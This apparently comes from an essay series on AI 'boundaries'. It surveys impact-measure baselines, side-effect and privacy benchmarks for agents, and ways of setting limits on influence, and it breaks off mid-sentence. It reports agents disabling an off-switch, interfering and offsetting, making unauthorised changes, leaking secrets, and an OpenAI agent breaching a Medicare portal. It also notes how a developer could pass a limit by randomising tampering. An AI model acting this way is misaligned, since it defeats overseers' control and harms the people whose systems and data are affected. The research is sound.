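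## Choosing a baseline, and how impact measures differ

After reading the AI's chosen message, Ada accepts the offer with probability 0.9. Suppose she would accept with probability 0.2 if the AI stayed silent and 0.7 if an ordinary salesperson wrote to her. Compared with silence, the message makes a difference of 1.65 bits. Compared with the salesperson, it makes a difference of only

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.17 bits.

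A measure's *baseline* is the situation with which it compares the AI's effect. An auditor worried about pressure on customers would probably choose silence as the baseline, while a company replacing its sales team with the AI would prefer the salesperson. They can agree on all three probabilities and still report figures that differ by a factor of ten.

Most of what researchers know about baselines comes from work on impact measures, which penalize an AI system for how much it changes the world. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* lists designing such penalties among eight problems that a better notion of boundaries should help with. The main papers on impact measures date from 2018 to 2021, and their experiments use gridworlds, simple games in which a software agent moves around a small board and learns by trial and error to collect points.

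### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write an impact penalty in a general form:

score = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where d measures how far apart two states are and β is the weight of the penalty. The weight is meant to separate intended effects from side effects. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, so an agent with that task earns enough to outweigh the penalty. An agent that could save a few steps by walking through a vase earns too little from the shortcut, and goes round.

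The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began, but this causes problems when anything else in the world can change. In one of the games, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, while the agent only has to reach a certain square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

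An AI could interfere with Ada in the same way. Suppose she is 50% likely to accept on Monday, and a friend's warning lowers that to 20% on Tuesday. With Monday as the baseline, her mind has changed by 0.28 bits, although the AI has done nothing. The AI could keep this change at zero by deleting the warning before she reads it.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The friend's warning reaches Ada in that world too, so it no longer counts against the AI. But this baseline can give an agent a reason to undo the good it has done. In another game, a vase is heading for the end of a belt, and the agent earns points for lifting it off. Without the agent the vase would have fallen and broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore collects its points and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is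 called *offsetting*. Similarly, the AI that explained the fraud to Ada and lowered her chance of accepting from 0.9 to 0.2 shows a deviation of 1.97 bits every day until it talks her back into accepting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt, and putting it back doesn't reduce the penalty.

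This baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the AI posts Ada a letter on Monday that arrives on Friday and raises her chance of accepting from 0.2 to 0.9. The deviation is zero every day that week, because on Monday her mind hasn't changed yet, and on Friday the letter will arrive whether or not the AI does anything that day.

To correct this, the designer can add simulations, which both papers call rollouts. After each action, a model simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, and what would have followed if it had skipped that action too. The measure then compares the two simulations. The letter now counts on Monday, because it arrives in only one of them. The auditor again needs a model of Ada, and a simulation that stops on Thursday won't include the letter.

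According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline includes an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. Using the starting state means assuming that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. Using inaction means assuming that the processes under way at that point would have arranged it well. Using stepwise inaction means assuming that people and other processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent does.

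It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so a measure with that baseline would let it spill any amount of coffee in the car without penalty. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but someone would have to find a suitable default for each task.

### Relative reachability

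The other half of the penalty is the distance d. The simplest choice is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline, but this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

Krakovna and colleagues use *relative reachability* instead. Let R(x; y) be γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y and γ is a number slightly below 1. If there is no route, R is 0. The distance is the average loss of reachability over all n states of the world:

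d = (1/n) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0).

They tested it on the sushi game, the vase game and a third game in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. Both moves are irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

With the simple distance, the agent pushed the box into the corner whatever the baseline. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, since a box in a corner puts many more states out of reach. In the other two games, the agent's behavior depended on the baseline. With the starting state as the baseline, it took away the customer's sushi. With inaction as the baseline, it usually put the vase back on the belt, unless γ was exactly 1 and only losses counted. That version doesn't penalize reversible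 acts, so the agent had nothing to offset. With relative reachability, the stepwise baseline worked in all three games.

These results show that the incentives exist, but the method doesn't extend to people as it stands. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states and used a perfect simulator to predict the effects of inaction. They describe the exact measure as intractable beyond gridworlds. Describing Ada with only 100 yes-or-no features already gives about 10^30 possible states. The formula also weights all states equally, so a state in which Ada is alive counts no more than one in which a chair has moved. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, which would bring people's values back into the measure.

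### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with aims. Their *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, uses a list of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on goal i after acting, or after doing nothing for one step. They divide the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(nothing), so that the units of the goals don't matter, and multiply it by a weight λ.

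Surprisingly, the goals can be random. The hope was that an agent which stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals also stays able to pursue the one its designers should have given it. The experiments normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The agent's behaviour was more sensitive to the weight λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the game and left it unable to pursue any other goal.

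The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent's operators are about to switch it off, the agent can gain the ability to pursue every goal on the list by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five games. The table gives the outcome for each.

| Agent | Keeps the crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a worker |
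|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability, which does poorly in the last row, would also succeed in all five games if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains. Most of the difference in these games therefore comes from the baseline and whether the measure penalizes gains, rather than from the choice between states and aims.

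Simulation also mattered, as a version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. In the paper's example, the agent can disable the switch at either of its first two steps. In a single-step comparison, disabling it at the first step adds only 1 point of penalty, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the next. A comparison with actual shutdown would add 250 points under the paper's usual settings.

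Counting gains has a price. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can hold an agent back from making changes that people want.

### Future tasks and the open door

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that we may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place, and it can't put flowers in a vase it has broken. So they reward the agent for the future tasks it could still complete:

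bonus = β D Σ F(i) γ^Nᵢ,

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need for it. D is the chance that the current task ends now. (If the number of steps is uncertain, one takes an average.)

This bonus leads to interference again, because a task that involves sushi is possible only if nobody has eaten it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues replace Nᵢ with the larger of Nᵢ and the number of steps needed from the baseline state. Keeping a task possible then earns nothing if the task would have become impossible anyway. They prove that this change removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events, where the modified bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

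In the sushi game, an agent with the exact future-task bonus interfered in every episode without a baseline and never with one. In games where the agent had to collect coins past two or three boxes, rewarding it for being able to return to the starting state didn't help. Coins vanish when collected, so the agent lost that reward regardless of what it did with the boxes, and it pushed them wherever was quickest. The future-task bonus prevented this in the smaller game, but the exact calculation ran out of memory in the larger one. There, an agent using a small neural network to approximate the bonus still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

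Krakovna and colleagues also reverse the 2018 advice and recommend running the baseline from the beginning. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. With a stepwise baseline and simulations, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the vase stays intact in that world, and closing the door is worthwhile.

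But in both closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt, the agent undoes its own effect. People want the first and not the second because they want the vase intact, and no baseline contains that information. The choice between the two inaction baselines seems to me to depend on a guess about whether an AI will more often have effects that people want undone or effects that they want kept.

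### Counting other people's prospects

All these measures concern what the agent itself could still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count what others could do instead. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ × own reward + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(final state),

where V describes how well someone can expect to do from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right description of whoever comes next. The agent doesn't need to know how many others there are. The coefficient α₂ sets how much it cares.

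This formula rewards helping as well as not harming. A second version replaces V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state), so improvements over the starting state add nothing to the score. A third version uses only the worst-off possibility.

In one experiment, two agents shared a workshop with a single key. An uncaring agent left with the key, scoring −24 points while the other agent scored −123. Returning the key lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so any α₂ above 1/90 made it return the key. With α₂ above 1, the agent waited and let the other go first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the other's by 8.

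The first version has a serious fault as a boundary rule because, if V measures Ada's wealth, it rewards the AI for overwriting her plan with one that will make her richer. The second version would neither reward nor penalise the overwriting. Someone could write V so that Ada values making her own decisions, but this requires knowing her preferences, which Critch hoped to avoid. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't say where a realistic set of such descriptions would come from, or how to compare different people's points.

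### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers have recently returned to side effects because AI agents built on language models can now send emails, edit calendars and change databases. Some of the new work keeps the form of earlier impact measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's random goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, and compares each proposed action with a default such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else.

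Other work measures reversibility without averaging over all states. *POLAR* (2026) scores a tool call by whether other calls could reverse it. The score is lower if they could only compensate for it at some loss, and zero if it uses something up permanently or has an effect outside the system. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), POLAR blocks calls that are hard to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into reversibility classes, cites both POLAR and relative reachability.

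*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which its operators can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, only some of which they can undo. Ada is part of the outside world. An email client may be able to recall a message before she opens it, but nobody can make her forget it once she has read it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark that does without an inaction baseline. Each of its 201 office tasks comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised, and

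collateral damage = changes the agent made − changes on the list.

For example, suppose a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on the internal outage ticket, the comment is collateral damage. When a request is ambiguous, the list is empty, and the agent should ask before it changes anything.

Across eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs contained at least one unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though the two completed similar shares of their tasks. A test that checked only whether the agent had met the user's goal would have missed much of this, since 12.8% of successful runs also contained an unauthorised change. Many of the unauthorised changes followed ambiguous requests, where the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs despite an instruction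 to ask. When the request was clear, the models went beyond it in only 4.1% of successful runs.

This measure is closer to a boundary measure than to an impact measure, because it depends on whose permission the agent had, not on how much it changed. A run counts once whether the agent posts a harmless comment or makes a disastrous cancellation. The measure works for an email account because somebody can write a complete list for it. For an operation on Ada, the list would have to include the terms of her consent.

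### Reversible tampering and an empty hill

Relative reachability and infiltration can disagree completely. Suppose the world's only two features are whether Ada plans to accept and whether an uninhabited hill is standing. In one step the AI can set her plan either way or level the hill, but nothing can rebuild it. Let γ be 0.99.

If the AI changes Ada's plan from "refuse" to "accept", it can reverse the change in one step, so relative reachability is about 0.005. If it levels the hill, two of the four possible states become permanently unreachable, and relative reachability is about 0.50. Infiltration ranks the two acts in the opposite order. An AI that replaces Ada's plan with a coin flip causes 1 bit of infiltration, the maximum for a one-bit plan. Levelling the hill causes none, because if Ada notices the change, she does so by seeing it.

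Overwriting Ada's plan scores low because the AI can reverse the change, since it can write any plan into her head. If its device broke after one use and left her stuck with the new plan, relative reachability would treat the change as far more serious. Disturbingly, the more complete the AI's control over her, the less the measure penalises each use of it. AUP would probably do a little better, because it might penalise the AI for acquiring a device that makes it better able to pursue many goals. But each later use would again add little to the penalty.

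Boundary measures have the opposite blind spot. The hill may have had rare orchids, or been where people from three villages walked on Sundays, but infiltration stays at zero unless somebody includes the hill in a protected region. A reward for future tasks would protect the walks, and the formula in *Be Considerate* would protect them if the walkers' enjoyment were part of V.

An auditor could penalise an AI for reducing Ada's empowerment, which measures how much her actions can affect her future. This could miss some of her losses, though it seems to offer a compromise. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment doesn't change if one possible state replaces another. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so it would get no penalty for destroying the vase. Similarly, an AI could take away Ada's option to sell her house and give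 her an option to sell her car without changing her empowerment.

### The baseline inside infiltration

Critch's formula for infiltration has no term for inaction or for an AI, but it still uses a baseline. Infiltration is the average KL divergence between how Ada behaves in her actual environment and how she behaves on average over all the environments that could accompany her present state. Her average behaviour is the baseline, and it depends on the distribution over histories, which someone has to choose.

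Suppose an AI always imposes "accept", while Ada's own rule would produce either plan equally often. At the step when the AI first acts, infiltration is

- 0 if the AI is present in every history;
- 0.04 bits if it is absent from 1% of them;
- 0.31 bits if it is absent from half of them.

So the auditor escapes the argument about what "doing nothing" means, but has to decide how often to imagine the world without the AI.

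Infiltration avoids some of the bad incentives. It counts each crossing when it happens and never subtracts anything later, so an AI can't improve its total by undoing something good. For the same reason, an AI that has overwritten Ada's plan by mistake has no incentive to repair the damage, as in the open door example. Writing her old plan back into her head would count as a second crossing.

### Who caused the crossing

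The environment includes everything outside Ada, so a virus, a surgeon, a burglar and an AI system all add to the same total. To find the AI's share, the auditor can subtract:

AI's share = infiltration with the AI − infiltration in the baseline.

The baseline now matters as much as it does for any impact measure. Suppose a neighbour has a device that overwrites Ada's plan with a coin flip one time in ten, which causes 0.052 bits of infiltration per step. The next table gives the AI's share while the neighbour is using the device, if he started using it after the AI arrived.

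| Where the neighbour got the device | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction, without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He built it himself | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI sold it to him | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0 |
| The AI sold it to him, but he would have bought one elsewhere | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the neighbour's crime counts against the AI. davidad's plan would rule this out, since his score was at first to cover only the AI's own effect. Under the stepwise baseline, the crime doesn't count against the AI even when the AI supplied the device, because by the time the neighbour presses the button, he has the device whatever the AI does. Simulations would count the sale against the AI, provided the model predicts what the neighbour will do with the device.

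The inaction baseline gives the most reasonable figures in the first two rows, but most people would want to hold the seller partly responsible in the third. If ten AI systems are all willing to sell such devices, no single system's refusal would change anything, so none of them is responsible under this baseline. The same is true of the three assistants that overrule Ada by majority vote.

Subtraction also allows negative shares. An AI that disables the neighbour's device has a share of −0.052 bits. If it then overwrites Ada's plans itself at the same rate, its share is zero. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a similar problem with their second formula, under which an agent might do harm and "just enough good to counterbalance" it. The auditor could refuse to count negative shares, or trace each crossing to its source by experiment, for example by switching off the two devices separately.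 Tracing seems better, because Ada has a complaint against the AI for overwriting her plans, whatever it did about the neighbour.

### Omissions and third parties

davidad's verdict on the withheld cure was that an omission pierces no boundary. Krakovna and colleagues take the same view of side effects in their 2020 paper. Doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but on their account the agent doesn't cause them. In the comments on *Agent membranes and formalizing safety*, someone asked davidad whether he was sure of this even if the disease is about to violate the person's boundary and the cure would prevent it.

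With an inaction baseline, an AI that does nothing crosses no boundary by definition, since its conduct and the baseline are the same. But this definition works well only for an AI that nobody depends on. Suppose an AI that runs a hospital pharmacy stops dispensing one night, and patients die. Measured against a baseline of "send no commands", it has done nothing wrong, but measured against "dispense what the doctors prescribe", it has killed people. The same applies to a driver who lets go of the wheel.

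The economy that AI systems take over and then abandon is a larger version of this case. If the baseline is a world in which the systems never acted, people still run their own farms and power stations, so the deaths caused by the abandonment count in full. Under a stepwise baseline, stopping counts as inaction, so it adds no penalty when it happens. Simulations would have added a penalty earlier, when the systems made people dependent on them, but would give the systems no further reason to continue. For an AI that already has people in its care, continuing that care seems a much better default than doing nothing. Somebody would have to write down what the care includes, much as a contract does.

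Third parties raise the opposite problem. One commenter wanted boundaries to help protect people "against anyone violating them", not only against the AI. A designer could try penalising the AI for all infiltration into Ada, whatever its source. The AI would then have a reason to stop the neighbour, but also to stop her surgeon and to keep her in a sealed room where she can't catch a cold. It wouldn't be penalised for the walls, because she can see them. It would be treating Ada as the agent in the game treated the sushi.

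Even a sensible safeguard can make others worse off. In one game in *Be Considerate*, the shortest path to an exit runs through someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever anybody walks through it. If the agent gives the owner's points the same weight as its own, it walks around the garden. If it gives them ten times the weight, it spends 50 points to build a fence, because preventing the owner's next 20-point loss is now worth 200 points to it. The next walker then has to take the long way. That might be fair for a garden, but the agent made the decision by itself, based on a weight its designer had set.

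Another participant in the discussion preferred to use technology to help people strengthen and defend their own boundaries. An AI could offer Ada a vaccine, or a program that detects forged messages, and leave the choice to her. This would interfere with her much less than standing guard over her. The vaccine would still cross her boundary, so a measure would still have to account for her consent.

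## Setting a threshold

A developer who must keep an AI system from violating Ada's boundary will want to know how much infiltration is allowed. The simplest threshold is zero, which makes any influence on her that bypasses her senses a violation.

### Why zero fails

Suppose a friend sits with Ada for an hour in a small closed room. The friend breathes out about 15 litres of carbon dioxide, and some of it enters Ada's blood without her seeing, hearing or smelling anything. If the limit is zero, this visit is a violation. An AI system couldn't comply either, because the computers it runs on give off heat. Better walls wouldn't help, because a region is completely isolated from an event only until light from the event has had time to reach it. If every action is a violation, the rule gives no reason to prefer breathing near Ada to drugging her.

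The philosopher Robert Nozick faced this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He describes a person's rights as a line around an area of moral space, and in chapter 4 he asks whether others may cross the line if they pay compensation. He thinks a general permission to cross it would leave people afraid. If strangers may break your arm as long as they pay, you will worry about your arm even if nobody ever touches it. But many ordinary acts, such as driving a car, carry a small risk of crossing someone's line, and banning them all would forbid nearly everything.

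Nozick looks for a principled probability below which a risk violates nobody's rights, but doesn't find one. He considers a limit on expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit could be no higher than a penny's worth of harm. If Ada's death counts as a harm of £2 million, this limit implies that anyone who exposes her to a risk of death above five in a billion violates her rights. Setting a threshold for q, the probability that the AI overwrites her plan, raises the same difficulty.

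Peter Railton used pollution to press the objection in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985). If people own their bodies and land as Locke's followers suppose, smoke that drifts over a fence is a trespass whether or not it harms anyone. Taken strictly, this view forbids most industry and many wood fires. Its defenders could relax it by weighing each intrusion against its benefits, but rights were supposed to rule out such weighing.

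Eric Mack replies in *Elbow Room for Rights* (2015) that rights exist so that people can live in their own ways. Rights that forbade people to light a fire or walk past a neighbour would defeat that purpose, so a sensible account of rights has to allow minor intrusions. David Sobel had already raised a problem for this kind of reply in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012). If an intrusion is allowed because it is trivial, then whether it is allowed depends on how much it matters to the victim, and ownership explains much less than it seemed to. Mack gives a good reason to set the threshold above zero, but his reason doesn't determine how high it should be.

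### Limits taken from the agent

Perhaps we could derive the threshold from how the agent itself works. The method for finding agents in unlabelled recordings already allows up to ε bits to leak through each blanket, and its user can choose the ε that gives the best predictions of what happens inside the agent.

This makes the limit depend on how much the agent's boundary already leaks. If the AI overwrites Ada's plans half the time, infiltration is 0.31 bits, and the method can identify her as a separate agent only if ε is at least that high. Setting ε that high means the AI's tampering has raised its own limit. With a lower ε, Ada's cluster fails the test and the method repeats the clustering with fewer, larger clusters. It will probably put Ada and the AI in the same cluster, so nothing the AI does to her would count as crossing a boundary.

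A limit could also come from the range of conditions in which the agent normally operates, which davidad partly relies on to decide whether a sound or a gift pierces a boundary. In the comments on *Agent membranes and formalizing safety*, someone described how engineers could do this for a machine. They specify which messages a component can receive, strip out information it doesn't need, and check that each input resembles the data on which they tested it. Because they know the error rate on such data, they know what the limit protects. But the boundary in question was a human being's, as another participant pointed out, and nobody has such test data for Ada.

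An auditor could instead base the limit on the agent's past, setting it at the level that infiltration exceeded on only 5% of her ordinary days. But then ordinary life would count as violating her boundary on about 18 days a year. Using other people's experience is worse, because a quantity of peanuts that is normal for most people can kill someone with an allergy.

The range also changes over time. Suppose a regulator reviews it every year and allows 10% more than the previous year's normal level, and AI systems use the whole allowance. A limit that starts at 0.01 bits rises to 0.026 bits after ten years and 0.108 bits after twenty-five, although no single year's increase looks alarming. Freezing the range would prevent this, but it would also keep a child's range fixed as the child grows up.

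Survival seems a less arbitrary standard. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert ask which of the information that a system has about its environment helps to keep the system in existence. They imagine an intervention that scrambles the correlations between the two and then see how well the system maintains itself. As a measure of this, which they call viability, they use

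viability = −H(state of the system at a later time).

The reasoning is that a living thing is alive in relatively few of its possible states, so if its later state is very uncertain, it is unlikely to be alive.

A boundary rule could use this test by comparing Ada's viability with and without the AI's influence. Poisoning her would count heavily, even if the AI was certain to do it and infiltration was therefore zero. But viability rises as uncertainty falls, so a body frozen solid would also score well. Similarly, an AI that always makes Ada plan to accept reduces the uncertainty about her plan from 1 bit to 0, which raises her viability by 1 bit.

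An auditor could avoid this by replacing entropy with Ada's probability of being alive in, say, ten years. But the AI could then overwrite all of her plans that don't affect how long she lives. The auditor would still need to choose a threshold, too. Someone who drives past Ada's house slightly lowers her chance of survival, so a rule against any loss of viability would again set the limit at zero, and driving past would break it.

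### Limits set by a price

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. It is the best-known case in which engineers have to choose how much influence to permit. A procedure meets the standard if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε.

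For Ada, one can put the AI's bit in place of the record. Given her present plan, action and message, we require for every possible next plan x that

P(x | do(E = 1)) ≤ e^ε P(x | do(E = 0)),

and the same with 1 and 0 exchanged. Suppose she departs from her own rule 1% of the time when left alone, and q is 0.01. If the AI's bit agrees with her rule, she departs from it with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If the bit disagrees, the probability is 0.0199. The second figure is 2.01 times the first, so ε has to be at least 0.70. Infiltration is only about 0.001 bits in this case, because it averages over everything that can happen, whereas ε depends on the worst ratio. If Ada never slipped, no finite ε would be large enough.

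Justin Hsu, Marco Gaboardi and colleagues proposed a way to choose the number in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014). Someone who joins a study can expect at most e^ε times the loss they would have expected otherwise. If that original loss is L, the organiser can compensate them with

(e^ε − 1) L.

A larger ε makes the study more accurate but increases the compensation, so the organiser's budget limits ε. Suppose Ada's departures from her rule cost her £10 per offer on average when the AI's bit matches the rule. With ε at 0.70, they could cost her up to £20.10 when the bit doesn't match, so compensation of £10.10 per offer would cover the difference.

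That answer is definite, but a developer who earns £1,000 from each overwrite could pay that amount and carry on. Nozick accepts something similar for pollution. He thinks a society should permit polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, including the cost of the pollution, and should arrange compensation. The same rule would let developers tamper with Ada's plans whenever the benefits exceeded the costs and she was compensated, but she might reasonably refuse to sell that permission.

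In practice, people have chosen ε mostly by negotiation rather than from a principle. Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed practitioners for *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019) and found no agreed method. Before the US Census Bureau published redistricting data from the 2020 census, it tested its method on records from the 2010 census with an ε of 12.2. Users complained that the figures were too inaccurate, and the Bureau raised ε to 19.61 for the 2020 data. That value allows one person's answers to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 330 million. The real effect is probably far smaller, since ε only bounds the worst case.

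### Limits set by permission

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from and violates privacy if it breaks them, regardless of the amount of information. The norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although it contains the same number of bits either way.

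*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) turns this into a test for AI agents that handle someone's email, calendar and notes. The benchmark has 5,873 simulated tasks in 986 sequences. Each sensitive fact has a list, hidden from the agent, of the people who may know it, and disclosing the fact to anyone else is a violation. In one sequence, a plant sitter should receive a door code and a plant-care guide, but not the owner's unrelated secrets. The guide may contain thousands of bits, while a forbidden secret could be the answer to a yes-or-no question, which is at most one bit.

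An agent can also reveal a secret without stating it. In one of Staab and colleagues' early trials, a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" and departures from procedure let a manager work out that they were the subject of a confidential audit. Whether such an agenda is a violation depends on what the reader already knows, so the team's method, PrivacyFlow, has the agent simulate what each recipient could infer before it sends anything.

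A norm that is clear to people can still be hard for a machine to follow. Across six models without PrivacyFlow, 86–92% of the leaks happened on steps where the agent achieved what the user wanted. In the three models where researchers tested it, adding an instruction to protect privacy changed the share of leak-free steps by at most 3.2 percentage points. PrivacyFlow prevented more than half of the leaks in every model, but most models completed fewer tasks with it.

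PrivacyFlow also lets an agent ask its user for permission, and GPT-5.4 asked at 89% of steps. When the researchers counted approved requests as acceptable, the share of sequences GPT-5.4 completed adequately without a violation rose from 70% to 98%. But another AI model played the user and approved nearly everything. Real people who received so many requests might stop reading them, which would make their approval mean very little.

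*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) studies where such norms come from. Its 110 tasks are ordinary office requests in nine simulated workplaces. For example, a manager asks an agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent should keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. Sometimes a document states the limit, but sometimes the agent has to infer it from several records or from what colleagues normally expect of each other.

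People mostly agree on these limits. Three reviewers judged 300 of the agents' attempts, and pairs of them agreed 93.3% of the time on average. Among the agents, GPT-6 Astra avoided violations in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. Agents probably violate these limits less often in offices than in these tests, because Li and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which another model had already behaved unsafely.

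Offices have had a long time to develop their norms, but nobody has a settled expectation about how persuasive a machine may be, or how much its maker may alter a user's mood. For new practices, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the existing norm, then asks whether the new flow of information serves the setting's purposes better. This is sensible, but people who disagree about what a school or a marriage is for will get different answers.

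Norms also differ between places. A commenter under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* saw this as an advantage, because developers could build systems that respect whatever boundaries the local law already protects. But people whom the law protects badly would get no more protection from the AI than they get from the law.

Requiring everybody's permission wouldn't solve the problem either. davidad has proposed that people negotiate over an AI's actions, considering only actions that leave nobody worse off than if the AI didn't exist. Thomas Cederborg objects that two fanatics are enough to rule out every action. If each regards the other as a heretic, and thinks an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI, at least one of them will refuse permission whatever the AI does.

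### The Medicare portal

A real case shows how people respond when an AI system crosses a boundary. In June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was researching Australian medical spending in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it lacked the usual safeguards of public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

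According to OpenAI's email to the government, quoted in Information Age, the model made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public data included aggregate statistics and internal file names. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* reports that the model also retrieved credentials, but OpenAI's email reports no evidence of that.

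The portal's public tables probably hold far more information than the agent took from the private files, though nobody seems to have counted the bits. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless condemned the access as unauthorised. His deputy, Richard Marles, told reporters that the agent had "scaled the fence" (TechRadar, *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*). OpenAI also used authorisation as the standard when it admitted, in a statement quoted by Edison, that the model had taken actions "we had not authorised it to take".

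Critch's formulas would probably have missed this breach at any threshold. The instructions came in through the public interface, which counts as the server's perception, and the files went out in its replies, which count as its actions. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore both zero. Description error would reveal the breach if the auditor took the server's decision rule from its specification, under which visitors can request statistics but can't run commands. A rule taken from the server's code would show no error, because the code let the agent in.

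The amount taken affected how seriously people treated the breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Albanese described it as minor, that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A rule that forbids only illegal crossings would therefore have permitted this one, even though it was unauthorised.

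The government has accepted a review's recommendations and plans to change that by setting up a regulator and making AI companies report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies will then need to know which incidents are serious enough to report, and they can't judge that only by whether an action was permitted.

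### Many small crossings

Anyone who sets a limit in bits also has to decide how to add up crossings over time. Suppose the limit is 0.01 bits, and compare three ways of tampering with Ada over 1,000 steps. In the first two, the auditor knows at which steps the AI takes over.

| What the AI does | Average infiltration | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces her plan with a coin flip at one step | 0.001 bits | 1 bit |
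| Replaces her plan with a coin flip at ten steps | 0.01 bits | 1 bit |
| Does so with probability 0.01 at every step | 0.005 bits | 0.005 bits |

A limit on the average allows the first AI to take complete control of Ada once, which may be enough to harm her if she is signing a contract at that step. A limit on the maximum rules out this AI but allows the third, which will overwrite about ten of her plans. A developer whose system fails the limit on the maximum because it tampers on a schedule could therefore make it pass by having it tamper equally often at random.

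The same thing happens with many systems. Suppose 200 AI systems each have a probability of 0.01 of overwriting Ada's plan at a given step. Each alone causes 0.005 bits of infiltration, so all of them pass. But the probability that at least one overwrites her plan is

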